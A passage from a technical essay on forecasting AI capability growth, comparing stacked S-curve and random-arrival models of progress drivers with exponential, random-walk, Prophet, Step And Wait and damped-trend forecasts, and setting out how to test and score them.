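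Uncertainty about λ widens the spread further. Suppose the estimate of 0.5 comes from three arrivals in six years. If step 1 draws a new λ for each run from the distribution that this record implies, the mean stays at 6, but the standard deviation rises to 5.7 and the chance of no arrival to 22%. Using one draw of λ for all 10,000 runs would leave out this uncertainty.

### Comparison with a random walk

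A random walk with drift also has a variance that grows in proportion to time, at least when the drift is known. With a drift of 1.5 a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 2.24, it has the same mean and variance as the arrival model on every date, but the distributions have different shapes. Over four years, the arrival model gives a 13.5% chance of exactly no gain, while the random walk gives a 9% chance that capability falls, which is hard to believe of AI. The arrival model's four-year median is also slightly below its mean of 6. If the gains are normally distributed, the median is 5.4, or about 230-fold growth.

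In practice, a forecaster would estimate the random walk's shocks from past yearly changes, and the band would usually be much narrower. If yearly shocks are half a doubling and the forecaster has five of them, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical four-year error of 1.9 doublings, or 1.3 units of x. The arrival model's figure of 4.5 is more than three times as large.

One of the two bands must be badly wrong. With sudden gains and 0.5 arrivals a year, 61% of years would have no progress, which is very different from the record of time horizons. But the narrow band may be misleading too, because when a driver's gain arrives slowly, yearly progress looks steadier than it is in the long run.

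Suppose each driver spreads its gain evenly over two years. The standard deviation of one year's progress then falls from 2.2 to 1.4, and neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.6 because the same drivers contribute to both. A random walk that treats the years as independent would give a four-year standard deviation of 2.9, while the true figure is 4.1. A forecaster should therefore allow for shocks that partly repeat, as Farmer and Lafond did, though it is hard to estimate how much they repeat from a few years of data.

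*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), which simulates series of inventions, lists as a known regularity that noise in the slope of a technology's log performance is proportional to the slope itself. The arrival model produces this pattern if fast-moving technologies have larger gains. If they instead had more frequent gains of the same size, the noise would grow only with the square root of the slope. This indirect evidence suggests that rapid progress in AI is no reason to expect a narrow band.

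### Averages in raw units

A forecaster who averages the simulated horizons in hours, instead of their logs, gets a very different answer. In the four-year example with normally distributed gains, the average growth factor is

exp(λt(E(exp(G)) − 1)) = exp(2 × (33.1 − 1)) ≈ 8 × 10²⁷

where G is the gain from one driver. The median is about 230. Most of that average comes from futures in which some 66 drivers arrive in four years, and the chance of exactly 66 arrivals is less than one in 10⁷³.

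Young (2009) gives a simpler example in *Large deviations*, the product of ten numbers that are each equally likely to be 0 or 2. The product is 0 in all but one of the 1,024 possible sequences, and in that one it is 1,024. The mean is therefore 1, although the product is almost certain to be 0. *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* gives the general rule that the average of a quantity growing by random multiplication always grows faster than its median.

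A simulation won't reliably find this average anyway. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching exercise, warns that simulated averages fluctuate greatly until there are enough runs to sample the rare events. In the AI example, 10,000 runs would usually include none with more than ten drivers, so the simulated average would be far too low and would vary wildly between batches. Quantiles don't have this problem. They also convert easily from logs to hours, since the median horizon in hours is the exponential of the median log horizon.

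### When the central forecast moves

The stacked model's average differs from the exponential's when the forecaster knows something that the long-run averages don't include. For example, if there are still 0.5 arrivals a year with a mean gain of 3, and each driver spreads its gain evenly over two years, then at a typical moment the drivers already under way have an average of 1.5 units left to deliver.

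| What the forecaster knows | Mean rise in x over four years | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Only the long-run averages | 6.0 | 400-fold |
| The current driver has nothing left | 4.5 | 90-fold |
| The current driver has just started and has all 3 units left | 7.5 | 1,800-fold |
| The current driver has 1.5 units left, and a typical successor will start in six months | 8.3 | 3,800-fold |
| The arrival rate is rising 15% a year | 7.2 | 1,400-fold |
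| The arrival rate is falling 10% a year | 5.4 | 210-fold |

(The last two rows also assume 1.5 units left in the current driver, with the arrival rate changing continuously.)

Knowing the current driver's position shifts the forecast by a fixed amount, here 1.5 units up or down. That is a quarter of the expected gain over four years but only a tenth over ten years. A changing arrival rate alters the slope, so its effect keeps growing. Most of the effort in a two-year forecast should therefore go into the current driver, while the trend in arrivals matters more in a ten-year forecast.

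The arrival rate already accounts for successors, so adding a visible one to a full set of random arrivals would count it twice. In the table, the visible successor, which starts in six months, replaces the next random arrival, which would otherwise take two years on average. A laboratory result should raise the forecast only if it is more promising than results usually are at that stage.

Ge and colleagues' product of two S-curves is an extreme case because it in effect sets the arrival rate of new drivers to zero. At any constant positive rate, the average forecast would eventually rise in a straight line again, even if both inflection dates were correct.

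### Regular waits and clustered arrivals

If each driver first needs several smaller advances, and these come at a constant rate, its hazard rate rises as the wait goes on instead of staying constant. The standard deviation of the wait is then its mean divided by √k, where k is the number of advances needed. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) derives this result for a buyer who replaces a product once enough improvements have built up. The paper has data on the gaps between frontier advances but doesn't fit the formula to them, so applying it to AI is only an analogy.

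With k = 4 and the average wait still two years, the chance that no driver arrives in the next four years is 4% if one has just arrived and 0.5% if the last arrived two years ago. With a constant hazard rate, it is 13.5%. The number of arrivals also varies less in the long run. *Rejuvenating functional responses with renewal theory* (Billiard, Bansaye and Chazottes, 2017), an ecology paper, gives its approximate variance over t years as t times the variance of the wait, divided by the cube of the mean wait. With k = 4, that is a quarter of the constant-rate figure.

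Burg and Ausubel's six waves of chip density were even more regular, with the gaps between midpoints varying by only about a fifth of the average. But those waves came from one industry that planned its improvements, and were fitted by looking for a repeating pattern.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which studies record-breaking progress, instead reports that breakthroughs come in clusters with occasional very long waits. It explains this with a model in which each radical innovation opens up a run of smaller improvements. In that model, the variance of the number of records grows roughly as the square of their average number, while for constant-rate arrivals the variance equals the average. If clustering merely doubled the variance of the number of drivers in the four-year example, the standard deviation would rise from 4.5 to 6.2. A list of three or four AI drivers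 is too short to show whether the waits between them are regular or clustered, so a forecaster should run both versions.

### Waits, sizes and overlap

Longer waits may also bring larger drivers, perhaps because ideas and computing power build up in the meantime. The average slope is still mean gain over mean wait, but the spread changes. Patch, Nazarathy and Taimre (2014), in *A Correction Term for the Covariance of Renewal-Reward Processes with Multivariate Rewards*, give the long-run variance per year as

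Var(G − aW) / E(W)

where G is the gain, W is the wait before it and a is the average slope. If a long wait tends to bring a large gain, the two partly cancel in G − aW. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between wait and size reduces the four-year standard deviation from 4.5 to about 3.7, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to about 5.1. These are rough figures for so short a period, because the formula describes the long run.

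Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a model with this kind of link, called Step And Wait, in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They used 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. The model draws both the waits and the step sizes from gamma distributions, which allow only positive values. One parameter lets a longer wait lead to a larger step, and another lets a larger step lead to a longer wait afterwards. Technologies with long average waits continued to have large steps.

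That finding compares technologies with one another, so it doesn't show that an unusually long wait within AI would bring an unusually large driver. Sood and colleagues also count any improvement in the best product on sale as a step, however small. Their method for handling short records may be more useful for AI. They estimate a technology's expected next wait from its own past waits and those of the other technologies, relying more on the others when the technology has had fewer waits. To forecast a path, they add the expected step after the expected wait and repeat. This produces a single path, so a forecaster who wants to estimate the chance of a plateau has to draw random waits and steps instead.

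Overlap can change the average as well as the spread. So far, each driver has delivered its full gain even after a successor arrived. But developers may move people and computing power to the new driver and leave the old one unfinished. Suppose each driver would deliver 63% of its gain in the first year, 63% of the remainder in the second, and so on, but stops when its successor arrives. If successors arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, the average share delivered is 1/(1 + λ). At 0.5 arrivals a year, the share is two thirds, which lowers the slope from 1.5 to 1.0.

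Doubling the arrival rate to one a year then raises the slope by only half, from 1.0 to 1.5, because the average driver now delivers half its gain. Less of the gain seems to be lost with pretraining and reasoning training, because developers have gone back to scaling pretraining.

### Prophet's simulated breakpoints

Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool from Facebook, simulates future changes of trend without modelling what drives them. Taylor and Letham designed it for business data, such as the number of events people create on Facebook (*Forecasting at Scale*, 2017). It models the trend as a series of straight lines or logistic curves joined at breakpoints. Users have to supply the ceiling for the logistic curves.

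Beyond the end of the data, Prophet assumes that breakpoints will be as frequent and as large as in the past. If there were S breakpoints in T periods, each future period has an S/T chance of another. Prophet draws each change in slope from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked and centred on zero, with a scale equal to the average absolute size of the past changes. It simulates many such trends and calculates the error band from them. Facebook's *prophet forecasting at scale* (2017), which announced the tool, describes this method as the default.

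The earlier series of 31 quarters had doubling times of 7, 5.5 and then 4 months. The slope rose by 0.47 and then 0.82 doublings a year, an average of 0.64. Each future quarter has a 2/31, or 6.5%, chance of a change in slope, so there is a 59% chance of no change over two years. The central forecast is the current exponential, because changes in either direction are equally likely. The standard deviation from future breakpoints is about 0.75 doublings after two years and 2.1 after four. It grows faster than in a model with sudden gains because a change in slope keeps adding to the error for as long as it lasts.

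Prophet gives almost no weight to a plateau in this example. A single break would have to cut the slope by 3 doublings a year to stop growth, and the chance that it does so is about 0.5%.

The band also depends on how many breakpoints the user allows. Taylor and Letham often start with one candidate a month and let the fit shrink most of the changes towards zero. Suppose the user of the 31-quarter series allows 24 breakpoints, and 22 of them show no change. The formula then predicts more frequent but much smaller changes, and the error band becomes about 3.5 times narrower, although the fitted trend is the same. Taylor and Letham call the assumption that the future will resemble the past in this way "fairly strong" and don't expect the bands to have exact coverage.

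### Reporting the assumptions

A simulation with this many inputs can produce almost any plateau probability, so readers need to see the inputs. The four-year example would need at least these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and last data point | Natural log of the 50% time horizon, November 2026 |
| Past drivers and their dates | Every driver counted, with the reason for counting it |
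| Current driver's remaining gain | 0 to 3 units, all values equally likely |
| Arrival rate | Estimated from three arrivals in six years, drawn afresh in each run |
| Size and speed of each driver | Normal, 3 ± 1 units, delivered evenly over two years |
| Links between inputs | Size independent of wait; old drivers finish after new ones arrive |
| Plateau | Less than one doubling in two years |

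The results should include several quantiles for fixed dates, alongside the forecasts from the single exponential and the random walk. Publishing the code and the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, lets others reproduce every run. Ge and colleagues published their code and stated the prior for every parameter in their model, so anyone can add a third driver and check how it affects the plateau.

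The code also needs a test on a simple case, because errors there would carry over to harder ones. With sudden gains of 3 ± 1, a known arrival rate of 0.5 and no further gains from the current driver, it should return a mean close to 6, a standard deviation close to 4.5 and a 13.5% chance of no arrival.

There are two ways to show how much the forecast depends on the arrival rate. Halving the rate alone lowers the four-year mean from 6 to 3, and the model no longer fits the past trend. Halving the rate and doubling the gain from each arrival keeps the mean at 6 but raises the chance of no arrival from 13.5% to 37%. The second comparison is usually more informative, because the past record determines the slope much better than it determines how many drivers produced it.

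## Testing the models against a single exponential

If drivers arrive at random and nobody has specific information about the next one, a stacked model and a single exponential with the same long-run slope have the same average forecast. A test that scored only their central estimates could fail to distinguish them even after decades. The two models differ in how much probability they assign to a plateau or a jump, and in how outside evidence about the current driver changes their forecasts.

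### Setting up the test

A hold-out test works best when it repeats the same forecasting exercise from many starting dates. On each date, every forecasting model gets the same data up to that point and predicts the same quantity at several lead times, such as six months, one year and two years. For AI, a sensible quantity is the log of the longest time horizon that METR has measured by the target date. If no new AI system has set a record by then, the value stays the same, so a stall counts as zero growth rather than as missing data.

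The test should use the data as they stood on the starting date. METR's March 2026 correction changed time horizons it had already published, and adding a benchmark to a capability index means re-estimating the abilities of old models. A forecaster therefore needs archived versions of the data as well as model release dates.

The same applies to the model, since a forecaster in June 2024 had no obvious reason to include a second driver. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down a procedure for counting past drivers, choosing ceilings and setting arrival rates, and then applying it unchanged on every starting date.

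The stacked S-curve model should be tested against at least four simple forecasts: no change, an exponential fitted to the full record, an exponential fitted to the last two or three years, and a random walk with drift. The no-change forecast is the minimum baseline because it requires no modelling. While time horizons double every four months, it is off by three doublings after a year and is easy to beat. If progress stalled, it would be nearly perfect, as it has been for the airspeed record since 1976.

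A complicated model looks better when it is compared with weak alternatives. In the interest-rate test by Pesaran and colleagues, the model that allowed for new breaks had a typical error about a third smaller than that of a model fitted to the full record, but only 13% smaller than that of a model fitted only to data since the last break (1.37 percentage points against 1.58).

### Scoring the whole distribution

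The midpoint forecasts can be scored by their average absolute error in doublings, which is easy to interpret and isn't dominated by one large miss. Scoring the rest of the distribution requires a rule that rewards forecasters for stating their actual beliefs, so they can't gain by overstating or understating their confidence.

The log score does this by taking the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. Suppose that over two years an exponential predicts 6 doublings of the horizon with a standard deviation of 1, while a stack predicts 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Six doublings would then have about twice as much density under the exponential as under the stack, but two doublings would have about 320 times as much under the stack. One such slowdown would therefore cancel the lead in total log score that the exponential gained from about eight results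 of six doublings.

The drawback is that a forecast with no error band gives zero density to everything except its own prediction, so a single miss makes its log score minus infinity. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, can handle forecasts of both kinds:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here y is the result, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average distance between a draw and the result, minus half the average distance between the two draws. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number rather than a distribution, the score equals the absolute error.

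Suppose a forecast gives even odds to 2 and 6 doublings. If either one happens, the forecast's average distance from the result is 2, and two random draws from the forecast are 2 apart on average, so the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. A forecast of exactly 4 doublings scores 2 in both cases. If the result is 4, that forecast scores a perfect 0 and the split forecast still scores 1.

For each lead time, a test should report the midpoint error, a distribution score, and how often the result fell inside the stated 80% range. If METR can establish only that a horizon is above 16 hours, the log score should use the forecast's total probability for horizons above 16 hours.

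Several common faults can decide the result before the comparison starts:

| Fault | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Scoring models on the data used to fit them | Favours whichever model has more parameters |
| Dating a break or naming a driver with hindsight | Gives the stack information that nobody had |
| Scoring in raw hours | Lets the few newest models decide the result |
| Trying many stacks and reporting the best | Turns luck into apparent skill |
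| Counting overlapping forecasts as separate evidence | Exaggerates certainty, because one-year forecasts made a month apart share eleven months |
| Entering a lower bound as an exact reading | Creates a false plateau |
| Testing only fields that kept improving | Hides the cases in which an exponential fails |

### The Step And Wait model

Sood and colleagues came closest to running such a test on real technologies. Their Step And Wait model keeps performance flat between sudden steps, much like an arrival model with sudden gains. They collected data on 26 technologies, from the galvanic cell of 1780 to display and memory technologies of the early 2000s. For each year they recorded the best product on sale by one main measure, such as lumens per watt for lamps or watt-hours per kilogram for car batteries. One technology had only a single observation, which left 25 for the test.

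Each technology has its own typical step and wait, which the model treats as draws from distributions that all the technologies share. Without explanatory variables, the expected next wait simplifies to a weighted average:

(c · W + n · w) / (c + n)

Here w is the average of the technology's own n past waits, W is the typical wait across all technologies, and c, which is estimated in the fit, is how many past waits W counts as. The AI landmarks of 2017, 2022 and 2024 are separated by waits of 5 and 2 years, so n is 2 and w is 3.5 years. If W were 5 years and c were 2, the expected next wait would be (2 × 5 + 2 × 3.5)/4, or 4.25 years. For a technology with no history, it would be 5 years.

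Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each series, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier data. Errors are in natural logs of performance. To treat the competing models fairly, they fitted the exponential and the S-curves to all the technologies together, as their online appendix describes, so that these models could also use data from other technologies in forecasting each one. In a second round they gave nearly every model the same explanatory variables, such as the number of competing technologies. They also shifted the competing curves to start from the last known value.

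| Model | Median error, no explanatory variables | Median error, with explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta (adapted from a model of shoppers' purchases) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (another model with sudden steps) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
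| Regression on yearly changes | – | 0.55 |

An error of 0.20 means missing by a factor of 1.22, and 0.45 by a factor of 1.57. Step And Wait has the lowest median error in both columns, and the explanatory variables widen its lead.

Step And Wait's lead over a forecast of no change is much less impressive than its lead over the exponential. With explanatory variables, its median error was zero in 2005 and 2006, which almost certainly means that at least half the technologies stood still in those years. Sood and colleagues also calculated percentage errors, dividing each error by the technology's level. By that measure, forecasting no change (6%) was slightly better than Step And Wait with explanatory variables (7%), which tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves. Without explanatory variables, Step And Wait had an error of 5%.

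Step And Wait was best or equal best on 10 of the 25 technologies, while the next most successful model, the logistic, was best on 5. That count leaves out the no-change forecast. In five of the ten cases its error was 0.00, presumably because performance didn't change and Step And Wait predicted no step, so a no-change forecast would have been just as good.

The errors for individual technologies further weaken the case against the exponential. With explanatory variables, Step And Wait was more accurate than the exponential on 13 technologies and less accurate on 12. The mean errors were nearly equal: 0.41 for Step And Wait, 0.42 for the exponential and 0.41 for the logistic. The medians are so far apart because Step And Wait was nearly perfect on technologies that barely changed. The exponential was more accurate on all seven technologies where Step And Wait's error was above 0.5, including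 LEDs, laser printers and fibre optics. AI is currently changing more like fibre optics than incandescent lamps, so the median is probably a poor guide to which model would forecast AI better.

The 25 technologies aren't independent tests either, because they come from only six markets and all the forecasts cover the same five years, which included a financial crisis. The test also scored only one predicted path per technology, although the model could have produced a distribution. It therefore doesn't show whether the model gives sensible odds of a long wait.

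### What made the waits longer or shorter

Newer technologies had larger steps and shorter waits between them. The next step also tended to come sooner for a technology that had already had many. Waits were longer in markets with more competing technologies, perhaps because the competitors shared a limited supply of money and researchers.

Despite this last result, more research directions in AI wouldn't necessarily delay the next driver. Sood and colleagues measured the wait for a step in one particular technology, whereas a forecaster of AI progress wants to know when the first of several possible drivers will arrive. If four directions each have half the hazard rate of a single well-funded one, their combined hazard rate is still twice that of the single direction.

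Neither the length of the last wait nor the size of the last step had a significant effect on the next wait. That fits the common assumption that successive waits are independent. The average of a technology's past waits didn't add anything either, but the model already allows for each technology's typical pace, so past waits may still be useful.

The data's main omission is research spending, which Sood and colleagues list as a limitation. They had expected newer technologies to improve faster partly because research budgets had grown and more researchers had better tools. The year of introduction may therefore be a proxy for research effort. If so, the results can't show how much additional research would shorten a wait, which forecasters need to know when AI companies are rapidly increasing their budgets.

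### Simple curves and damped trends

Other forecasting comparisons also give reasons to use fewer parameters. Meade and Islam's *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) tested 17 growth curves on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries, fitting each curve to 20 years of data and forecasting the next 10 or 11. The simple logistic, the Gompertz curve and a version of the logistic that starts from the latest observation significantly outperformed more flexible curves, such as the extended logistic.

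Telephone ownership suits an S-curve unusually well because households eventually have all the telephones they want. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing a simple S-curve over a flexible one than for choosing an S-curve over an exponential.

Competitions between forecasting methods have produced a different challenger, the damped trend. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie proposed shrinking the trend a little in each future period. If the current trend is b per period, the predicted rise over k periods is

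b · (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ)

where φ is between 0 and 1. They tested the method on 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had assembled for a forecasting competition. It was more accurate than extending a straight-line trend, especially at long lead times.

A damped trend applied to the log of the time horizon makes a slowdown the central forecast without modelling what drives progress. With a trend of 3 doublings a year and a damping factor φ of 0.8 per year, it predicts 2.4 doublings in the first year and 4.3 over two years, while the exponential predicts 6 over two years. The forecast eventually levels off 12 doublings above today's horizon. A stacked model that predicts a slowdown should be able to beat this method, which is much simpler.

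The damped trend would have done badly on recent AI data. From a five-hour horizon in January 2026, the exponential fitted since 2023 predicts 36 hours a year later, and damping it with φ = 0.8 lowers the prediction to 24. By autumn, the reported horizon was already about 40 hours. The competition series came mostly from business and economics, where trends may fade more readily than in a field whose budgets grow several-fold a year.

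Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, attribute the damped trend method's success to its flexibility. The best-fitting parameters usually reduce it to one of its simpler special cases. For example, setting the damping parameter φ to 1 restores the ordinary trend, and setting it to 0 removes the trend. A stacked model could have the same safeguard if its fitting procedure could return a single exponential whenever the evidence for separate drivers is weak.

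### When it pays to model a break

Finding a real break doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In 1996 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson found that breaks were common in US economic series but that modelling them hardly improved forecasts. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) quotes their conclusion that such changes may be "only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective".

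Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, explain why. Data from before a break bias the estimate, but throwing them away leaves fewer observations and a noisier estimate. In the simplest case, an average growth rate changes by δ at a known date, with n₁ observations before it and n₂ after it. If the noise is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, discarding the old data gives a smaller expected squared error only when

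δ² > σ² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose the time horizon grows by 0.43 doublings a quarter for 20 quarters, then speeds up to 0.75. If σ is 0.5, the forecaster should drop the old data three quarters after the break. If σ is 1, keeping the old data gives a better forecast for more than four and a half years after the break, even though the forecaster knows when it happened.

Forecasters usually don't know when a break occurred, which adds to the difficulty. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated several kinds of break 5,000 times each. When the break came at observation 25 of 100, the average estimate of its date was observation 16 for a small break and 24 for larger ones. Methods that didn't try to date the break did best when it was small, while methods that dated it first did best when it was large. A formula designed to balance bias against noise was generally slightly worse than discarding the old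 data, because it needed accurate estimates of the break's date and size.

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, developed a test based on this trade-off. An ordinary test checks whether the trend changed at all, whereas theirs checks whether it changed enough for a model with the break to forecast better. For a single break at a known date, this raises the 5% threshold for the test statistic from 3.84 to 7.00. Across 130 monthly US series, the standard test for a break at an unknown date detected one in 22% of the estimation windows, but their test detected a break large enough to improve forecasts in only 10%. With a forecasting model that used more past months, the figures were 11% and 4%.

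Their test also improved forecasts. In windows where at least one test found a break, using theirs to decide when to drop old data reduced the average squared error by 5% with the simpler forecasting model and 7% with the other. The gain came largely from ignoring breaks that were real but unhelpful.

Bauwens and colleagues found that models with breaks usually had slightly better midpoint forecasts but worse forecast distributions, and reported that the average differences weren't statistically significant. However, they describe an odd significance test, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation across series. The usual test divides by the standard error, which is about six times smaller for 39 series. If their description is accurate, the average midpoint advantage of 1.3% on quarterly series is about five standard errors from zero, rather than 0.8. The advantage is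 still small, and 39 series from one economy are far from independent.

### What one change of driver can show

Forecasters have good measurements from before and after only one change in the driver of AI progress, the arrival of reasoning training in late 2024. METR's series starts with a model from 2019, so it misses the arrival of deep learning and the transformer. It covers the spread of RLHF in 2022, but there were few models to measure then, and people disagree about whether RLHF was a driver at all.

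Epoch AI's comparison is the best test on this record so far. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on three of its four measures. The comparison covered five lead times, the longest of which was one year. It scored only the midpoints of the forecasts and did not include a forecast of no change. Epoch AI describes its method for ranking the curves as approximate rather than a formal statistical test. It also chose to separate reasoning from non-reasoning models with hindsight, so the result is only weak evidence that a stacked model would have predicted the change.

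Forecasts made before the event are more informative. Two prominent arguments about what drives progress implied a slowdown in 2026: the early inflection point in the Wharton curve, and the limit on how long reinforcement learning could keep taking a larger share of compute. But time horizons kept growing at about the faster pace through the autumn. Two misses are not much evidence, though, since even a method that was right half the time would miss twice in a row one time in four.

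The number of handoffs needed for a decisive test depends on how much better the stacked model is. Suppose each handoff gives one independent comparison, won by the model that scores better over the surrounding years. If the two models are equally good, the stacked model wins half the time. The table shows how many handoffs would give an 80% chance of a result significant at the 5% level, and how long they would take at AI's rate of three landmarks in 16 years.

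| Share of handoffs the stack would win in the long run | Handoffs needed | Years at AI's past rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 43 |
| 75% | 23 | 123 |
| 60% | About 155 | More than 800 |

Even if every handoff were a win, it would take five of them, or about 27 years, before luck became an unlikely explanation (the chance of five wins in a row by luck is 1 in 32). A long-run share of 90% seems optimistic, given that Step And Wait beat the exponential on only 13 of 25 technologies.

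Testing the odds of a plateau takes a similarly long time. Suppose a stack gives a 10% chance of a plateau in each two-year period, an exponential with an error band gives 1%, and the stack is right. Each period without a plateau favours the exponential by a factor of 1.1, while each plateau favours the stack by a factor of 10. On average, it would take about 21 periods, or 42 years, for the evidence to favour the stack by 20 to 1. There is also a 48% chance that the first seven periods, or 14 years, would pass without a plateau, and the evidence would then favour the exponential by a factor of almost two.

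Forecasters can get an answer sooner by applying the same written procedure to many technologies. Burg and Ausubel's six waves of chip density contain five handoffs, and particle accelerators, lighting and data storage could supply enough others to reach 23. The sample would have to include fields such as airspeed, where no new driver followed the last one. The procedure would also have to identify each new wave using only the data available at the time, which Burg and Ausubel didn't attempt. Even a clear win wouldn't show that handoffs in AI resemble those in chips and lamps. Forecasters could begin to check that by publishing full forecast distributions for AI now, before anyone knows what the next driver is.
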